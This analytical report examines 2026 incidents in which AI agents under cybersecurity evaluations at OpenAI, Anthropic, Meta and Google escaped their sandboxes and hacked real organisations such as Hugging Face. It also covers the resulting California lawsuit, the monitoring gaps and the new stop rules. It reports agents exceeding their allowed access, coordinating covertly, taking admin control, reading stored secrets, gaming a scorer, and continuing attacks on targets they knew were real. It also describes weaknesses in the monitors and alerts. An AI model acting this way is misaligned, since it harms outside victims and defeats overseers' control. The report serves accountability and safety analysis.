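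But the Accord is not legally enforceable, and Trump described it as "morally binding". A company that ignored it would risk embarrassment and perhaps the president's displeasure. If an agent damaged an outsider's systems, the outsider could not use the Accord to claim compensation.

### California's suit against OpenAI

Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, told KQED that if a foreign state had carried out the same intrusion, people would call it cyber-espionage and probably a breach of the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The act is a criminal law aimed at people who intentionally enter computers without permission. OpenAI's staff told the models to hack, but not to break into another company, so a prosecutor would have trouble finding a person who intended the intrusion.

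California brought a civil suit instead. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* in San Francisco on 16 November 2026. Reuters describes it as the first suit by a state over the cyberattacks. The claims below are the state's allegations, and no court has ruled on them.

The suit makes two claims. The first is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the state says OpenAI misled people about the safety of its testing and let its agents enter other organisations' systems without authorisation. The second is public nuisance, the legal term for harm to a whole community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that the potential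 harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value.

The nuisance claim could matter more for future tests. A company can reduce its exposure to a deception claim by promising less, but this doesn't help if the test itself is the nuisance. OpenAI could respond that testing without safeguards has great social value because the results help it design protections for the public. The state could accept this and still argue that OpenAI should have contained the models better.

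#### What the state alleges about OpenAI's decisions

In the complaint, the California Attorney General calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" given OpenAI's decision to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. The state alleges that OpenAI knew its models could find new vulnerabilities and behave destructively, and that it deliberately removed the protections its public products have. The state also blames an internal culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. If a court agreed, an engineer's mistake in setting up the sandbox would be at most part of the explanation. The main fault would lie in the decision to run the test under those conditions, a decision for someone with authority over the company's risk tolerance.

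The environment and the monitoring raise the separate question of whether OpenAI did what it had promised. The state says that OpenAI assured the public of strict control and constant oversight during experimental testing but failed to comply with its own policies. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the complaint, names the Preparedness Framework as one of these policies. The state reads the framework as calling for continuous, robust monitoring. OpenAI could point to the framework's loose wording on monitoring, but its broader public assurances may be harder to defend, because an ordinary reader would not expect them to exclude the most dangerous tests.

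The state also alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs, in the weeks before the attack, that its agents had already escaped and were misusing other people's resources. If someone at OpenAI saw the signs and ignored them, that person made a decision and should have to defend it. If everyone missed them, the fault lies with whoever decided that the existing monitoring was good enough. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

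Myrow (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*, reports that an OpenAI agent hacked into an Australian government portal for health statistics in June, the month before the attack on Hugging Face. If OpenAI knew about this at the time, it had a clear warning that its agents could reach real systems. But according to the complaint, OpenAI and others identified similar attacks after the one on Hugging Face. If the Australian case was among these, it is better evidence of weak monitoring than of leaders ignoring a warning. The delay also harms the victim, who can't secure the system or tell the people affected until someone reports the intrusion. Reuters notes that AI companies have often disclosed such breakouts weeks or months later, sometimes only after independent researchers had found them.

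California's complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the complaint says OpenAI had publicly reported 27 of these incidents. Those it describes include agents reaching the internet during tests, entering outside services such as the RubyGems code repository, and obtaining administrator access to critical systems at OpenAI itself. The total is not a count of successful cyberattacks, and it doesn't show how serious the typical case was. But it weakens any suggestion that losing control was a freak event, and it makes it harder for senior managers to treat each case as a technical fault for engineers to fix.

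On 20 September, after OpenAI had strengthened its security, an agent in a training run allegedly escaped its sandbox and contacted an outside chatbot. The complaint says that OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the run did not stop automatically and continued for another two hours before human reviewers intervened. If this is correct, OpenAI's arrangements for acting on the detection failed. The rapid cut-off that OpenAI announced in November helps only if someone on duty has the authority to stop a run and uses it.

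#### What the state wants, and how OpenAI answers

California is asking the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged violations and test its models safely. It also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged misconduct and pay up to $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two defendants, the penalty would be up to $400,000, a trivial sum for a company of OpenAI's size. The total could be much larger if the court counted violations another way, such as by the number of people who saw a misleading statement.

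The court order would probably matter more than the penalties. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that a judge could require better monitoring and other safeguards. He also thinks discovery, in which each side must hand over evidence, could produce a fuller account of what happened. Internal records might show who approved the test, who knew about its network access and whether anyone objected. Myrow points out that much of this may stay private if the parties settle before trial.

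OpenAI denies obstructing the investigation. The state says the company answered its subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri says the company briefed the attorney general's office several times and has not found another incident as severe as the attack on Hugging Face. He adds that OpenAI has published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying misaligned behaviour by its agents (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

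Pusateri also says the suit appears to single out OpenAI over a challenge that "every major AI lab" has identified. This argument has some force. If no developer can yet contain such models reliably, OpenAI may have been no more careless than its competitors, and rules for the whole industry would be fairer than a suit against one company. But the argument also helps the state show that the danger was foreseeable, since OpenAI can't easily claim to have been surprised by a danger it says every major lab knows about.

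### Whom the law can reach

California's complaint names two organisations as defendants, OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, but not Sam Altman, any director or any engineer. It also lists "Does 1–100", placeholders that let the state add individuals or other companies later. For now, the state treats the test as something the organisation did. This protects junior staff from blame for decisions above their level, but it also means that the executive who accepted the risk, if anyone did, may never have to explain why.

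Other states are asking more about individuals. In an August 2026 subpoena about the July intrusion, the Alabama Attorney General (2026) defines "OpenAI" to include its employees, officers and board members. This widens the search for records without accusing any of those people. According to The Next Web, Alabama also wants the name of everyone at OpenAI who raised a safety concern. Investigators could use those names to trace whether an engineer's warning reached someone with the power to stop the test. But engineers may be slower to put concerns in writing if they expect state lawyers to interview them as a result.

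The Alabama subpoena grew out of a letter that 15 attorneys general sent to Altman on 3 August. According to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, they called on OpenAI to preserve its records, protect employees who report unlawful or harmful conduct, and stop the testing that led to the breach until it could show that such testing was safe. The last request would put the burden of proof on the people who want to run a test, much as AISI now does for internet access. The letter is not a court order, so OpenAI could decline.

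A complaint by the Florida Attorney General states that both of California's defendants are Delaware corporations, so their directors might face a separate kind of claim under Delaware law. Under the *Caremark* decision of 1996 and later cases, directors can be liable if they make no good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting central risks to the board, or if they have such a system and consciously ignore the problems it reveals. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), Delaware's Supreme Court let a case proceed against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker, after contaminated products had killed three people. The shareholder who sued had plausibly alleged that the board had no system for monitoring food safety. Containing dangerous models during tests is arguably as central to an AI developer as food safety is to an ice-cream maker. Still, these cases are hard to win because the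 plaintiff must prove bad faith, which is much worse than poor judgement. Courts are more willing to find bad faith when directors tolerate lawbreaking than when they misjudge a business risk. OpenAI's directors could point to their Safety and Security Committee, and a court might then ask what the committee knew about the tests. A 2023 decision about McDonald's extended oversight duties to executives, who must report serious warnings in their own area to the people above them. Shareholders usually bring such claims on the company's behalf, so any damages would normally go to the company, and a victim such as Hugging Face would have to sue separately.

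## Who decided what in the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

Court records may eventually show who approved the test that led to the attack on Hugging Face. Until then, most of the evidence about the human decisions comes from OpenAI, which published a short disclosure on 21 July 2026, then a technical report and a longer post on 26 August. Agents taking a cybersecurity evaluation got round the controls that isolated them from one another and from the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, hundreds of them took part in a break-in at Hugging Face in an attempt to pass the test. Nobody at OpenAI told them to do this, but people there had set the conditions of the test, and in the preceding weeks staff came across similar behaviour three times without permanently stopping the work.

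### How OpenAI set up the test

In its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) said it had intentionally left its deployment safeguards off because the test measured hacking ability. This is a better reason for leaving off the classifiers than for leaving out the standing instructions, production software and automatic reviewer, as OpenAI also did. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), ChatGPT's production software and instructions can make attacks on infrastructure more than 100 times rarer. OpenAI measured this only after the attack, so whoever chose the settings did not have the figure. The company has not published how much the same set-up would lower a model's score.

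The case for leaving out monitoring is weaker still. OpenAI already used automated monitors that read a model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out as it works) and flag signs of misbehaviour. These monitors covered many of its largest training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not this evaluation. A monitor that only reads an agent's work does not stop the agent from solving a task, so using one need not have lowered the capability score. OpenAI says in its technical report that it had historically concentrated this monitoring on coding, which explains the gap but is unrelated to measuring capability.

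The unusually large reasoning budgets and the 198 tasks (out of 898) that no OpenAI model had solved also appear to have encouraged the misbehaviour. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the evaluation but 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to join the discussion.

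An evaluation team has a reason to keep unsolved tasks in a test, since a model that solves one has done something new. The team could give agents less time on those tasks, or reward an agent for reporting that a task looks impossible. OpenAI had the results it needed to do this before July. The company says it identified the 198 tasks during its investigation, so the person who set the budgets may not have known how many tasks were likely to keep agents searching until their time ran out.

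The scoring made this worse. The published version of ExploitGym disqualifies agents that reach the answer without exploiting the intended flaw. OpenAI's internal version left out this check, but agents had read about it online and believed it applied to them. Most already had the right answer by cheating, according to OpenAI, and many kept attacking Hugging Face for days because they thought the scorer would reject it. Without the check, an agent could also get a high score by cheating, so OpenAI could not tell from the score whether the agent could exploit the flaw.

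OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol, which it already sold, alongside an internal research model trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The research model did most of the damage. OpenAI first described it as a "pre-release model", but said a week later that it had never intended to release it. OpenAI's main reason for testing without safeguards was to design protections before release. That reason is weaker for a prototype that customers would never use, although the results could still guide protections for staff or for later models. A safety process that starts when a release is proposed might also never have examined this model.

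### Late May: one team notices

According to OpenAI, the agents first messaged one another on 12 May, during a training run in which an agent lacked a file it needed. On 26 May, agents used a shared internal service to reach the internet. Around the same time, an internal team noticed an agent using the improvised message board, as well as some internet access that OpenAI had not allowed.

At least one team therefore knew about the behaviour more than six weeks before the attack. OpenAI doesn't say which team it was, whether the team told anyone, or whether it had the authority to stop the training run. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the team could have acted and chose not to, or lacked the authority and failed to warn someone who had it.

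The team may reasonably have been unconcerned by what it saw. A note from one agent asking for a missing file looks more like a curiosity than a threat, and OpenAI learned the scale of the behaviour only when it searched old records after the attack. OpenAI writes in its technical report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, but in a post published the same day it writes that they "should have". OpenAI concedes with "should have" that someone made a mistake, whereas "could have" might mean only that the signals are clearer in hindsight.

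The research model was in training during this period, and training rewards a model for whatever gets the task done, including methods its developers did not intend. OpenAI later found that serious cases of unauthorised communication, such as agents sharing data, rose sharply over one of the training runs that produced the model, and it thinks training reinforced this behaviour. Pausing the run in May to investigate might therefore have prevented some of the behaviour that appeared in July, as well as protecting the network.

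### 27 June: on-call staff let the evaluation continue

On Saturday 27 June, a security tool alerted OpenAI to scanning inside its research network. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym evaluation and found that agents were using an internal service to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run.

This was the clearest early chance to intervene, because the responders had a largely accurate picture and the evaluation was still running. They had found agents misusing a service that was not one of the agents' targets, though in defence of their advice, a security team would expect some scanning during a hacking test. Agents had also gained administrator rights over the service the day before, which was worse, but the responders seem to have missed this, since OpenAI reports finding evidence of it only on 5 July.

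OpenAI says that the on-call staff "advised", which suggests that someone else decided. It doesn't identify that person or say whether the advice reached anyone in charge of the evaluation. If the on-call staff decided themselves, they were in effect accepting a risk to the company and to outsiders on a weekend shift. OpenAI doesn't describe any rule that told them which behaviour should end a test. Without such a rule, a responder has to justify stopping an expensive run over a false alarm but usually doesn't have to explain letting it continue.

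### 5–7 July: OpenAI repairs the service and restarts the tests

The agents' heavy use of the internal service made it fail late on 4 July. Responders investigated on Sunday 5 July, found that agents had taken administrator control, and took the service offline the same day. They revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the weaknesses they had found, and had a rebuilt version running early on 6 July. OpenAI also reported the flaw to the software's maker. As a response to a security fault, this was quick and fairly thorough.

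Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. By six minutes past midnight (UTC) on 8 July, agents had reached the internet again.

OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board or understand the significance of the agents' communication. Yet some people below them knew about the board. On-call staff had identified it eight days earlier, and another team had seen agents using it in May. The rebuild wiped the board, which removed the most visible evidence of the problem from the live system, although OpenAI had preserved the old storage.

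The leaders appear to have treated the episode as a break-in that happened to involve AI agents, in which case the natural response would have been to close the hole and resume work. Someone who knew about the earlier warnings might have asked why agents kept attacking the company's own systems, and whether they would look for another hole once this one was closed. OpenAI describes repairs to the service during those two days, but no change to the impossible tasks, the reasoning budgets or the lack of monitors.

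The restart needed its own risk decision because the evidence had changed. OpenAI says it had tested and validated the sandbox before the incident, but by 5 July its staff knew that agents could take over a service connected to it. OpenAI does not identify who approved the restart, what conditions that person set, or whether they knew about the advice of 27 June. The on-call staff could argue that they were judging an odd event during a hacking test, but by the time of the restart, agents had already disabled a company service, and whoever restarted the evaluations had time to ask for a wider review.

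### 8–20 July: the attack and the delayed stop

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, investigated the agents' behaviour with Redwood Research, an AI safety group. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI's experiments launched tens of thousands of agents, with further batches on 10 and 11 July. About 1,200 agents joined the message board, and about 700 of those took part in the attack. OpenAI doesn't explain whether a person started each batch or software launched them on a schedule. If a person did, each launch was another chance to check how the earlier agents were behaving.

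The attack ended without any recorded decision by OpenAI to stop it. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and contained it on its own systems. Many of the agents' runs also ended at about the same time early on 12 July, and METR doesn't know why. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer that wanted to know whether its data was safe.

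On Sunday 19 July, OpenAI's security tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC about unusual activity on the same internal service. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and access keys, and gained administrator control of a research cluster. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face breach on 20 July and blocked the evaluation completely.

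OpenAI's timeline doesn't explain the delay on 19 July. The responders may have needed time to understand the alert or to find someone with authority to stop the runs, and they may also have lacked a quick way to stop them. OpenAI has since started building tools that find and halt evaluations across the company by type, which suggests that it had no such tools or inadequate ones. By 23 July it reported that it had shut down all work with the research model's family, but it found and shut down another version on 29 July, so authority to stop runs is of limited use without a way to find them all.

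### Nobody named as approving the test

OpenAI describes the evaluation as "routine testing" in its technical report. That report, the July disclosure and the August post do not give the name or job title of anyone who approved the test, its settings or the risk it created for outsiders.

OpenAI says that after the attack, its Safety Advisory Group and its board's Safety and Security Committee reviewed the work to fix the problems, and that staff regularly briefed the committee on emergency controls. It doesn't say that either body knew about the test beforehand. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, avoided journalists' questions about the incident on 23 July, saying that the company was still investigating. The technical report published a month later dealt mainly with security and model behaviour.

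Someone may have approved the test, and OpenAI may have left this out to protect an employee or its legal position. Or nobody may have had to approve it, because ExploitGym ran under a standing permission for cyber evaluations. The word "routine" and the lack of a sign-off requirement in OpenAI's published policies favour the second explanation but don't prove it. If it is correct, California's allegation of poor oversight is more about the approval process than any one engineer's choices. OpenAI could largely answer the question without naming anyone, by publishing the approver's role and what that person knew.

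The outside review doesn't fill this gap. Two METR employees and one Redwood researcher spent six days at OpenAI. The agreed review period was 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the records they read date from 7 July or later. The scope excluded OpenAI's own investigation, its planned fixes, the earlier incidents in training, and the later attack on OpenAI's systems. The reviewers therefore concentrated on what the agents did and why, rather than on the people who had seen warnings or restarted the tests.

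Within those limits, the review is fairly strong evidence. The researchers had about 1,300 records of agents' work, including the agents' unedited reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. METR took no payment, though it accepted about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis. It also reached its own conclusion about the agents' motive. OpenAI first said they were seeking the test's solutions, but METR found that they were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked.

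The reviewers acknowledge that they had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents, which were often unreliable. OpenAI could remove any non-public information, although METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the review notes. METR also acknowledges that wanting companies to keep inviting outsiders in affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions. It did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication or check its claims.

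The account of who knew what in May, June and early July therefore depends on OpenAI's own statements. The company was writing for state investigators, among others, so it had reasons to be careful. Its admissions against its own interest, especially about the advice of 27 June and the delay on 19 July, are probably reliable. The omissions deserve more suspicion, because leaving out a name or a meeting is much less risky for a company than stating something false.

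### The new stop and escalation rules

In August, OpenAI announced that it was adding a procedure for misaligned behaviour to its plan for AI safety incidents. The last column of this table is an interpretation of what each rule would have required during the summer.

| Rule | What OpenAI announced | Likely effect in June and July |
|---|---|---|
| Severity triggers | Behaviour such as trying to cross a boundary, or unauthorised coordination between agents, requires escalation and a set response | On-call staff would have had to escalate their findings on 27 June, even if they thought them harmless |
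| Defined ownership | The plan specifies which safety, security and other teams must join a response | Specialists in model behaviour would have joined the security staff on 5 July |
| Decision rights | The plan specifies who may pause or end an activity, isolate systems, notify those affected and approve a restart | A particular person would have answered for resuming evaluations on 7 July |
| 30-minute pause | For the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false | Responders would have paused the runs by about 12:33 on 19 July, before agents read the secrets |

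On 27 June, the evaluation continued because nobody saw a sufficient reason to stop it. Under the new 30-minute rule, uncertainty is a reason to pause, and a responder who pauses an evaluation can point to company policy if the alarm turns out to be false. This matters most for junior staff, who might otherwise hesitate to interrupt a senior colleague's experiment.

The other three rules were less complete in August. OpenAI wrote that it was developing the severity triggers and would identify the teams and clarify the decision rights. It listed the decisions that need an owner but did not name the owners. For example, it wrote that someone must approve a restart, but not whether that person is a team leader, the head of safety or the chief executive.

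The company has written clearer rules for stopping a dangerous test than for starting one. The stopping rules begin with an alert or an employee's observation, so they do not settle who must approve a test before it starts.

### What the replay test measured

On 29 October, OpenAI published an account of its expanded monitoring. The company had replayed the agents' recorded behaviour from July with its current monitors running. OpenAI says the system alerted the security team in the replay about 30 minutes after the agents first left their isolated environment, and more than 30 hours before the breach of Hugging Face.

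That would have been ample time to stop the runs. The replay is good evidence that the missing monitors mattered, but OpenAI ran it itself, and nobody outside the company has published a check of the result. OpenAI had also used what it learned from its investigation to make its monitors better at finding this kind of behaviour, so the replay is weaker evidence of how they would handle a new case.

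The replay also doesn't test how staff would have responded to an alert. OpenAI's tools raised alerts on 27 June and 5 July, and each time staff investigated before letting evaluations continue or resume. An earlier, clearer alert would have helped in July only if the person who received it had stopped the runs.

### The September breach as a real test

On 20 September, a model in a training run reached an outside chatbot, and the breach tested how people would respond. The model was trying to identify the writer of a blog post, and it sent the chatbot 19 questions, the first of which asked for the capital of France. The direct consequences seem to have been slight, but the run had crossed a boundary that OpenAI had spent two months strengthening.

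*Durum ciddi*, from the Turkish technology site DonanımHaber, reproduces OpenAI's timeline. In that timeline, the model received its first outside reply at 09:50, and the monitors raised a highest-priority alert at 10:02. A human reviewer acknowledged the alert at 10:05, and the run continued until 12:34.

Detection worked well, and a person responded within three minutes on a Sunday. But under the 30-minute rule, which OpenAI had announced less than four weeks earlier, responders should have paused the run by about 10:32 unless they had shown that the alert was false. The breach was real, and they stopped the run two hours after that deadline. The rule may have been unclear to the people on duty or difficult to carry out, or they may have chosen to keep watching. Business Today, reporting OpenAI's October account, presents the quick review as an advantage because the team could investigate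 while the run was still under way. That may be useful for research, but the rule exists to stop an activity while its safety is in doubt.

OpenAI's later response was much stronger than its response in July. It suspended evaluations, training and much of its other work with tool-using models while it fixed the weaknesses. It also began testing the whole chain from alarm to response. DonanımHaber reports that the company found similar earlier attempts, and that in some cases the monitors had treated a failed connection as proof that nothing was wrong. An attempt to cross a boundary is a warning even if it fails, as were the failed and partial attempts in May.

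In its October account, OpenAI also says its monitors produce too many false alarms to alert staff about every kind of work at all hours, which limits round-the-clock stop authority. Alerts about frontier training can go out at any time, alerts about other work go out only during working hours, and alerts about internal coding agents do not go out at all. In August, OpenAI had said that the most severe alerts would reach staff at any time, without limiting this to frontier training.

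An evaluation such as ExploitGym is not training, so on the plainest reading a misbehaving agent could now trigger an alert that nobody receives until the next working day. This matters because 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all fell on weekends, as did the start of the attack. OpenAI's alerts on those days came from separate security tools, which may still reach someone at any hour. But those tools had not led anyone to stop the runs before the attack, and the new monitors are supposed to make up for that.

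Outside evidence on the monitors is limited and somewhat out of date. METR and Redwood Research tested them from 21 July to 11 August and published a summary in October. They found that about 10% of the internal coding activity that the monitors should have covered may have gone unreviewed between May and July. The test was a pilot and covered the version in use before OpenAI's expansion, and OpenAI could withhold information it considered confidential. OpenAI says it has fixed most of the weaknesses and is still working on one repair.

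OpenAI is also working on a system that would automatically pause an activity if nobody dismissed a critical alert within 30 minutes. This would help when the person on duty is asleep or can't find a manager. It might not have shortened the September run, because a reviewer was already looking at that alert. To cover such cases, the system would have to treat an alert as open until someone authorized to let the run continue had recorded that decision.

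## Evaluations at Anthropic, Meta, Google and the UK AI Security Institute that reached real systems

OpenAI built, configured and ran the evaluation that reached Hugging Face, so it made all the decisions that its account leaves out. In the other known cases of 2026, two or more organisations shared the work. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google each had models tested in environments belonging to Irregular, a security company that simulates corporate networks for hacking tests. The developers say they expected these environments to have no internet connection, but they had one. AISI ran its own test in July and left the connection open on purpose.

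The published accounts are fairly clear about who set up each environment. They say very little about who had accepted the risk.

### Anthropic's four incidents

After OpenAI's disclosure of 21 July, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 of its evaluation runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports six runs in which its Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations. In four runs, models attacked a company that happened to share the fictional target's name, and obtained credentials and several hundred rows of a live database. In another, a model published malicious software in a public code registry, and 15 real systems ran it. In the last, a model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company.

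The earliest of these incidents dated from April. In August, while collecting records for an outside review by METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in transcripts that its first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. According to Anthropic, each of the seven runs involved 10 to 34 hours of active work, so a person watching would have had plenty of time to step in, but nobody was watching closely enough. The two victims that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed the intrusions either.

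According to Anthropic, Irregular built the environment and chose the fictional company's name. Anthropic removed the classifiers and monitoring that protect its released models but kept the models' safety training. It also wrote in the prompt that the model was in a simulation and had no internet access, and it set no limits on where the model could look for the flag. Anthropic says both companies could have reviewed the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly.

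Anthropic's report doesn't say who approved any of these tests. Anthropic cites a "blameless postmortem culture", in which engineers describe mistakes openly because they won be punished for it, and says it is approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". This position is more generous than Meta's or Google's. But a blameless report can still include the role of the person who approved a test. Anthropic could write that a particular manager approved the configuration assuming the network was sealed, which would explain the decision without condemning anyone.

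In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It partly withdrew this view in September, after more analysis. It now thinks the models were reckless in pursuing the task and tended to explain away considerable evidence that they were on the real internet. This moves some of the responsibility back to Anthropic, which trained the models, even if a contractor left the network open. Nothing in its pre-release checks had suggested misbehaviour this severe, so even an approver who knew the network was open might have underestimated the danger.

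In a second letter, dated 2 September, Greg Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, complains that Anthropic had not fully answered his question about when staff must escalate an incident to leadership (Casar, 2026). He also asks again whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular had noticed unusual activity before 23 July, and who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing the network logs. Asking whether anyone had noticed is a good choice, because one of the most revealing details in OpenAI's account was that a team noticed something in late May.

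### What Anthropic halted, and what it restarted

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it began the search. According to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, internal cyber evaluations restarted after a brief pause, and external ones on unreleased models had also resumed by the end of August, under new rules. The company also paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks, and some were still waiting for a manual review when it published the post.

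Before July, Anthropic had "largely" relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It has since added a classifier that checks for attempts to escape the environment and for unexpected internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This is faster than OpenAI's 30-minute rule and doesn't depend on a responder's willingness to interrupt a run. But whoever sets the classifier's sensitivity has a lot of power, and Anthropic doesn't identify that person.

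The new rules for outside testers deal with most of what went wrong. Testers should work without internet access by default, verify this before every evaluation, confirm that each task is solvable, and monitor the runs live. They should also phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims about the environment ("You do not have internet access"), because an instruction still applies if the network is open by mistake, while a claim can turn out to be false, as it did here, and mislead the model about its situation.

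The rule for exceptions is weaker. If a test needs the internet, Anthropic "will work with" the evaluator to determine whether they can reliably detect and halt a run that exceeds its scope. The condition is sensible, but the two organisations seem to share the decision, and Anthropic doesn't say which of them can refuse an exception or how senior that person must be. The July incidents happened partly because two organisations thought they had a shared understanding.

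Anthropic attributes only a few decisions to particular groups. In one of them, in early April, the security team directed a company-wide effort to strengthen defences and put it ahead of other work, including research where necessary. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy, and each team had to meet strict criteria before going back. This was months before the disclosures, so it wasn't a reaction to them, and it is good evidence that Anthropic can put security ahead of speed. But the company concedes that the effort overlooked evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all".

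Anthropic also found that human reviewers of training environments had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false positives, which kept flawed environments in use for longer. The company is tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning.

In the post, Anthropic attributes almost every other decision, including the pauses and the restarts, to an unspecified "we". It also says it is building controls to prevent employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections than the new ones. This suggests that an individual employee could previously do so without approval.

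### Meta and Google

Meta confirmed its own case on 5 August. Willison (2026) quotes a CNN report in which a Meta spokesperson blames "a misconfiguration by Irregular", its contractor, for giving a model internet access. The model then exploited a vulnerability in another company's service, according to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Meta's statement leaves out what the company had checked beforehand and who at Meta had agreed to the test.

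Two days later, Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester asked Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, what approval process governs a decision to run a model with reduced cyber refusals, and "who at Meta is authorized to approve such a configuration" (Blunt Rochester, 2026). She also asked whether the teams involved followed the company's approval and risk-assessment procedures and, if not, what accountability measures resulted. She set a deadline of 7 September. Meta could answer all of these questions with job titles and dates, without revealing anything useful to an attacker.

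Google's case became public last, although the tests took place in May. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, reports that Gemini broke into three companies, once by guessing passwords and twice with credentials it found in a public repository. Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, said her team had contacted the companies and worked with its partner on the changes "they've now made to their testing processes", so the process that needed changing was again the contractor's.

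Irregular told Google about the incidents in late July, but Google confirmed them only on 18 September, after questions from the Wall Street Journal. In The Tribune's *Google’s Gemini breaks out of test environment to hack three external firms*, Google argues that the event did not warrant disclosure because the model did no damage and stopped once it identified the targets as real. Google compared the process to a bug bounty, in which a company pays outsiders to find flaws in its systems. The comparison is poor because the three firms had not agreed to anything, while a company that offers a bounty invites people to look and tells them the rules.

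Adkins also said that "the model acted appropriately". Even if she is right, Google may still have been wrong to allow the test. Whoever approved it couldn't have known that the model would stop, and in one of Anthropic's incidents the model recognised that its target was real and carried on.

### How outsourcing splits the decision

In August, Irregular wrote in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that its engineers had chosen the fictional name and run a background check, which failed to find the real domain. Its customers had helped identify the scenario, in which a malicious employee tries to reach a company's database, as a risk worth testing. A typical assessment involves thousands of simulations and takes 48 to 72 hours. The breaches occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps, so they were hard to spot among the hacking the models were supposed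 to do.

Under this arrangement, the developer decides which model to test, possibly an unreleased one, and which safeguards to remove, while the contractor designs the scenario and builds the network. Each company knows more about its own part. Judging the risk to outsiders requires considering both the model and the network, and unless the companies agree who will do this, each can reasonably assume that the other has. A turnaround of two or three days leaves little time to check. Irregular doesn't say who sets that schedule, but if it follows the developers' release dates, the developers' managers are responsible for some of the time pressure.

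Calling the cause a "misconfiguration" doesn't show who approved the test. A network is misconfigured if it differs from what someone intended, so using the word presupposes that the companies had agreed on what they wanted. The accounts conflict on whether they had. Irregular told the Wall Street Journal that the model was not supposed to get online. Anthropic writes of a misconfiguration but also of a "misunderstanding" between the two companies. Sabin reports that an unnamed source told Axios the developers and Irregular "weren't fully aligned" on procedures and safeguards, in evaluations that typically had internet access.

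If the source is right, Irregular's engineers may have left the connection on as usual while Anthropic wrote a prompt for a sealed network. They would have lacked a written agreement about the network and a person with the authority to settle it, but neither would have made a technical mistake. One anonymous source is thin evidence, but Irregular's own remedy is consistent with this account. It plans a clearer process for documenting each test's set-up with its customers "to prevent future misunderstandings".

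Even if one engineer's simple mistake left open the connection through which the model reached the internet, Anthropic would still have to explain why it approved the test with so little else in place to stop an attack. Engineers misconfigure networks fairly often, so that possibility is part of a test's residual risk. Anthropic had allowed a model to attack targets without its usual classifiers, behind a barrier that nobody had properly verified. Whoever approved that accepted the possibility that the barrier was open, whether or not they thought about it.

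It is also unclear how widespread the error was. Irregular says the problem came from a single evaluation scenario, while Anthropic says each of its first three incidents involved a different scenario. One faulty scenario could be an individual's oversight, but open connections in several would point to how Irregular normally built its tests or what it had agreed with its customers, and managers are responsible for both.

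The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* quotes Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, who objects that a shared cause doesn't turn several incidents into one. He notes that Irregular gave no dates and named no owners for its corrective measures, so an outsider can't check whether anyone has carried them out. Justin Elze of the consultancy TrustedSec had little sympathy for the difficulty of monitoring, saying "this is essentially the job they're supposed to be performing".

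### AISI's deliberate choice

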